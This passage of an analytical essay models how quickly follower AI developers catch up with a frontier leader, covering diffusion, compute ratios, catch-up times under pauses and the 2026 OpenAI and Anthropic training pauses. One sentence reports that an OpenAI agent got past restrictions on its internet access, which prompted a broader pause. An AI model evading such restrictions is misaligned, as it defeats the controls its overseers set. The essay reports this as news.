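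If both developers stop raising their budgets, improvements in chips and methods still increase effective compute 4.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 19.3 months.

When spending stops growing, the lag rises gradually from 10.3 months to 19.3. The follower still has to cover the last 10.3 months of the leader's fast progress, but now at the slower rate, so its lag grows by 5.6 months a year. After 19 months, it reaches the level the leader had when the slowdown began. From then on, it is covering progress the leader also made at the slower rate, so the lag stays at 19.3 months. The gap in points is 12 throughout.

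This result holds only if the follower also stops raising its budget. If it kept increasing its spending 3.5-fold a year while the leader's stayed constant, it would match the leader's budget in 22 months.

### A follower that borrows from the leader

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. To do this he models how a follower gains on a leader. The follower advances at speed r through its own research. Through diffusion, it also closes a share δ of the capability gap each month. If the leader advances at speed v, the gap G changes each month by

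change in G = v − r − δG

The gap stops changing when diffusion and the follower's own research together match the leader's speed:

settled gap = (v − r)/δ

Dividing by the leader's speed converts this gap into months:

**settled lag = (1 − r/v)/δ**

For example, suppose the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, the follower gains a fifth as much from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month. The gap then settles at 7 points, which is a lag of six months. If the frontier's speed doubles and nothing else changes, the gap grows to 15.8 points and the lag to 6.8 months.

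The lag can't exceed 1/δ, which is 7.5 months here, however fast the leader goes. A follower that does no research of its own lags by this much. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap between them also doubles, but the leader covers that distance in the same 7.5 months. A follower's own research shortens the lag, but a fixed amount of research shortens it less when the leader moves faster.

If findings spread very fast, the lag almost disappears. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the extreme case where every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead. It notes that real open releases fall short of this because they come late and leave some research private.

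The assumption that r stays the same matters. If whatever speeds up the leader also speeds up the follower's own research in the same proportion, the lag in months doesn't change, although the gap in points still grows. A new training method that anyone can use might have this effect, but AI research assistants that only the leader has would not.

### An older theory of catching up

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps studied a similar problem in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They wanted to explain why better-educated farmers and managers adopt new methods sooner. In their theory, the technology that people actually use improves faster the further it is behind the best technology known. If the best technology grows at a rate n, and c measures how readily people adopt it, then

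settled gap, as a share of the technology in use = n/c

With n = 2% a year and c = 10%, the best technology settles at 20% above the technology in use. Doubling n to 4% widens the gap to 40%. In both this theory and Gan's, a faster frontier widens the settled gap.

The lag in time, ln(1 + n/c)/n, falls from 9.1 years in the first case to 8.4 years in the second. In the second case, the technology in use is further behind the best, but the best technology was at that level more recently.

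The two theories differ because Gan's follower closes a fixed share of the gap on a capability scale, while Nelson and Phelps's follower closes a share of the gap in the technology itself. If we treat effective compute as the technology, doubling the gap in ECI points much more than doubles the gap in effective compute, so Nelson and Phelps's follower makes more than twice as much progress through copying.

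For each theory in the table, the follower starts six months, or 7 points, behind a frontier moving at 14 points a year. The table shows where the lag in time and the gap in points settle if the frontier moves at other speeds while the follower's own research and ability to copy stay the same.

| Speed of the frontier (ECI points a year) | Fixed compute ratio | Nelson and Phelps | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
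| 7 | 12 months, 7 points | 7.9 months, 4.6 points | 4.5 months, 2.6 points |
| 14 | 6 months, 7 points | 6 months, 7 points | 6 months, 7 points |
| 28 | 3 months, 7 points | 4.2 months, 9.9 points | 6.8 months, 15.8 points |

### What happened when the frontier sped up in 2024

The frontier's pace on the ECI rose from 6 points a year to 14 after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, which gives a rough test of the three theories.

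DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B set records for Chinese models in May and June 2024, shortly before the change. Another six models did so between January and July 2026, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The table compares the two groups' average lag and gap on release, measured against the trend line for the frontier at the time. It also shows what each theory predicts for 2026 from the 2024 figures.

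| | Lag (months) | Gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, May–June 2024 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| Predicted for 2026, fixed compute ratio | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Predicted for 2026, Nelson and Phelps | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Predicted for 2026, Gan | at least 10.6 | at least 12.5 |
| Measured, January–July 2026 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

The lag became shorter while the gap in points became wider, which fits Nelson and Phelps's theory best. The fixed compute ratio correctly predicts the direction of the change in the lag but doesn't explain the wider gap. Gan's theory is right about the gap but wrong about the lag.

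Measuring against actual frontier models instead of trend lines gives the same pattern with larger changes. The average lag fell from 14.3 months to 5.5, while the average gap rose from 3.2 points to 7.4. The 2024 lag was so long by this measure because GPT-4 was a very large jump, and both Chinese models still scored below it more than a year later.

This is weak support for any theory, because the first group has only two models and each score is uncertain by several points. Chinese companies had also become much more experienced by 2026.

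Gan's theory could also fit the record if followers got better at copying. A follower that only copies would have had to go from closing 9.4% of the gap each month to closing 14.3%. That is plausible, since reasoning models gave followers a new method to imitate and more useful answers to train on.

Progress also came in larger steps than any of the three theories assumes. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, scored 9.6 points below OpenAI's o1. R1, released 25 days later, scored 3.0 points below o1. At 13.3% a month, diffusion would have closed the gap by only about one point in that time. The formulas can describe an average over several releases, but they can't predict the effect of one new method.

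### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

If the leader stops, a follower six months behind will catch up in six months if it can keep moving at the leader's old speed. But a follower that borrows from the leader slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to borrow.

With the leader stopped, the gap shrinks each month by r + δG. For a starting gap D, Gan derives the catch-up time

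**catch-up time = ln(1 + δD/r)/δ**

The table continues the earlier example after the leader stops. The follower starts 7 points behind and gains 0.24 points a month through its own research. The last column gives the usual backward-looking lag.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap (points) | Monthly progress through diffusion (points) | Measured lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0.93 | 6.0 |
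| 3 | 4.1 | 0.55 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the end, it depends almost entirely on its own research.

The measured lag is misleading when the frontier stops. Because months keep passing while the leader makes no progress, the lag grows from 6 months to almost 12 even as the follower closes the gap, then drops to zero when the follower catches up. The gap in points is a better measure during a halt.

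The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

### How much borrowing a 12-month catch-up implies

Gan also uses his formula in reverse, to estimate how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader. Let u be the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then,

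catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that borrows nothing catches up in a time equal to its lag, so its ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1. The ratio rises as the follower borrows more. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio is 2, which requires u = 3.9. The borrowed share of progress, u/(1 + u), is then about 80%.

| Lag | Catch-up time | Ratio | Share of progress borrowed |
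|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 58% |

The answer is just as sensitive to the catch-up time. If a follower six months behind needed nine months instead of 12, the borrowed share would be 58%. If it needed 18 months, the share would be 94%.

Both inputs come from the AI Futures Project's post of 5 August 2026, which put the American lead at "about 4-8 months" and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The post shows no calculation for either figure. The AI Futures Project spent less than a week on the post's proposals and describes them as less polished than its earlier plan for an international pause.

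The AI Futures Project expected a long catch-up time partly because it already believed that much of China's progress came from American models and algorithms. Gan's calculation turns that belief into a percentage, so the 80% isn't independent evidence that followers borrow most of their progress. Gan says the share is implied by the model and not directly measured.

A 12-month catch-up time could also arise without any special contribution from diffusion. Under the illustrative growth factors, a follower six months behind has 3.8 times less effective compute than the leader. If the leader stops and the follower's budget stays constant while chips and methods keep improving, the follower closes that gap in 11 months. But if methods stop improving because the leader was their main source, closing the gap through better chips alone would take four years. The catch-up time therefore depends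 heavily on whether the follower's budget keeps growing and its methods keep improving after the leader stops.

Gan's fuller model allows for growing compute and for AI that speeds up research. Fitted to the same two inputs, it gives a borrowed share of 81%, with diffusion closing 10.6% of the gap each month. It also implies that the follower's own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

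That looks too low for the strongest followers, which probably have closer to a tenth of a leader's compute. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a tenth of the compute gives a follower about 32% of the leader's research speed at the same level of capability. He tests similar cases with a six-month lag. At 27% of the leader's speed, the follower catches up in 9.1 months and borrows 61% of its progress at the start. At 42%, it catches up in 7.6 months and borrows 41%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall between these cases, so if it is six months behind, a catch-up time of eight or nine months is more consistent with them than 12.

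### A leader that slows down, and pauses that both sides join

A leader can slow down a lot without being overtaken if its followers mostly borrow. In Gan's theory, it keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the example with a six-month lag, that minimum is a fifth of the leader's normal speed.

But if the leader slowed to half its normal speed, its lead would settle at 2.6 points, down from 7. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would need about seven months to catch up, instead of 12.

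In the fuller model, the leader normally spends half its compute on making its models more capable. It can cut that share to about 0.86% and still stay ahead, because its total compute keeps growing and the follower's own research is assumed to be slow. If the leader cuts the share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. If the follower's research were faster, the leader couldn't cut its share nearly as far without being overtaken.

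A leader overtaken during a pause may not stay behind either. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed and moves ahead, after which the follower has nobody to borrow from. The leader then restarts with all the compute it has accumulated, and less than four months later it is the first to reach the end of the scale, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

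If both sides agree to pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but the time needed to close it still shrinks because both continue to acquire compute. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. One that waited a year would need 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7.

The leader would therefore have less and less time to notice a violation and respond. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. That figure depends on payoffs and monitoring costs he chose for illustration, and halving the monitoring cost raises it to 31.8 months. The result that the catch-up time shrinks depends much less on those choices.

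Leaders can also try to lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security against theft, adds 2.9 months in the fuller model. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and chip controls might achieve this. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of either measure.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the second half of 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*,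 2026).

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

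The August pauses are a poor test of what happens when the frontier stops, because the public frontier kept moving. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI scored it at 167 on the ECI, almost two points above Epoch AI's earlier trend line for that date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. The pauses also covered only certain kinds of training, so the companies could continue other research.

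Even a complete stop of two weeks would have been hard to detect. In the example with a six-month lag, the follower would have gained about 0.6 points, while the uncertainty in a single model's score is several points. If every leader had stopped from 25 September until 3 December, the follower would have gained 2.3 points, which would still be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between releases.

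The latest measurements don't clearly show that followers are catching up. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind the frontier in December, while the ECI put Kimi K3 five months behind in July, but the two estimates use different methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 18-point gap to Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index suggests that followers are losing ground, although a new test accounts for part of that gap.

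The tighter defences against distillation and the new US limits on overseas computing would also have slowed followers just as the pauses gave them a chance to narrow the gap.

The time followers take to match GPT-6 Astra may provide better evidence. They recently needed about eight months to match a frontier model, and at that pace they would match Astra around May 2027. If the pauses had stopped the whole frontier, Gan's theory would predict a longer wait, because followers would have had nothing newer to borrow from. But other leaders have kept releasing stronger models, so a delay past May 2027 would more likely be due to the restrictions on chips and distillation.
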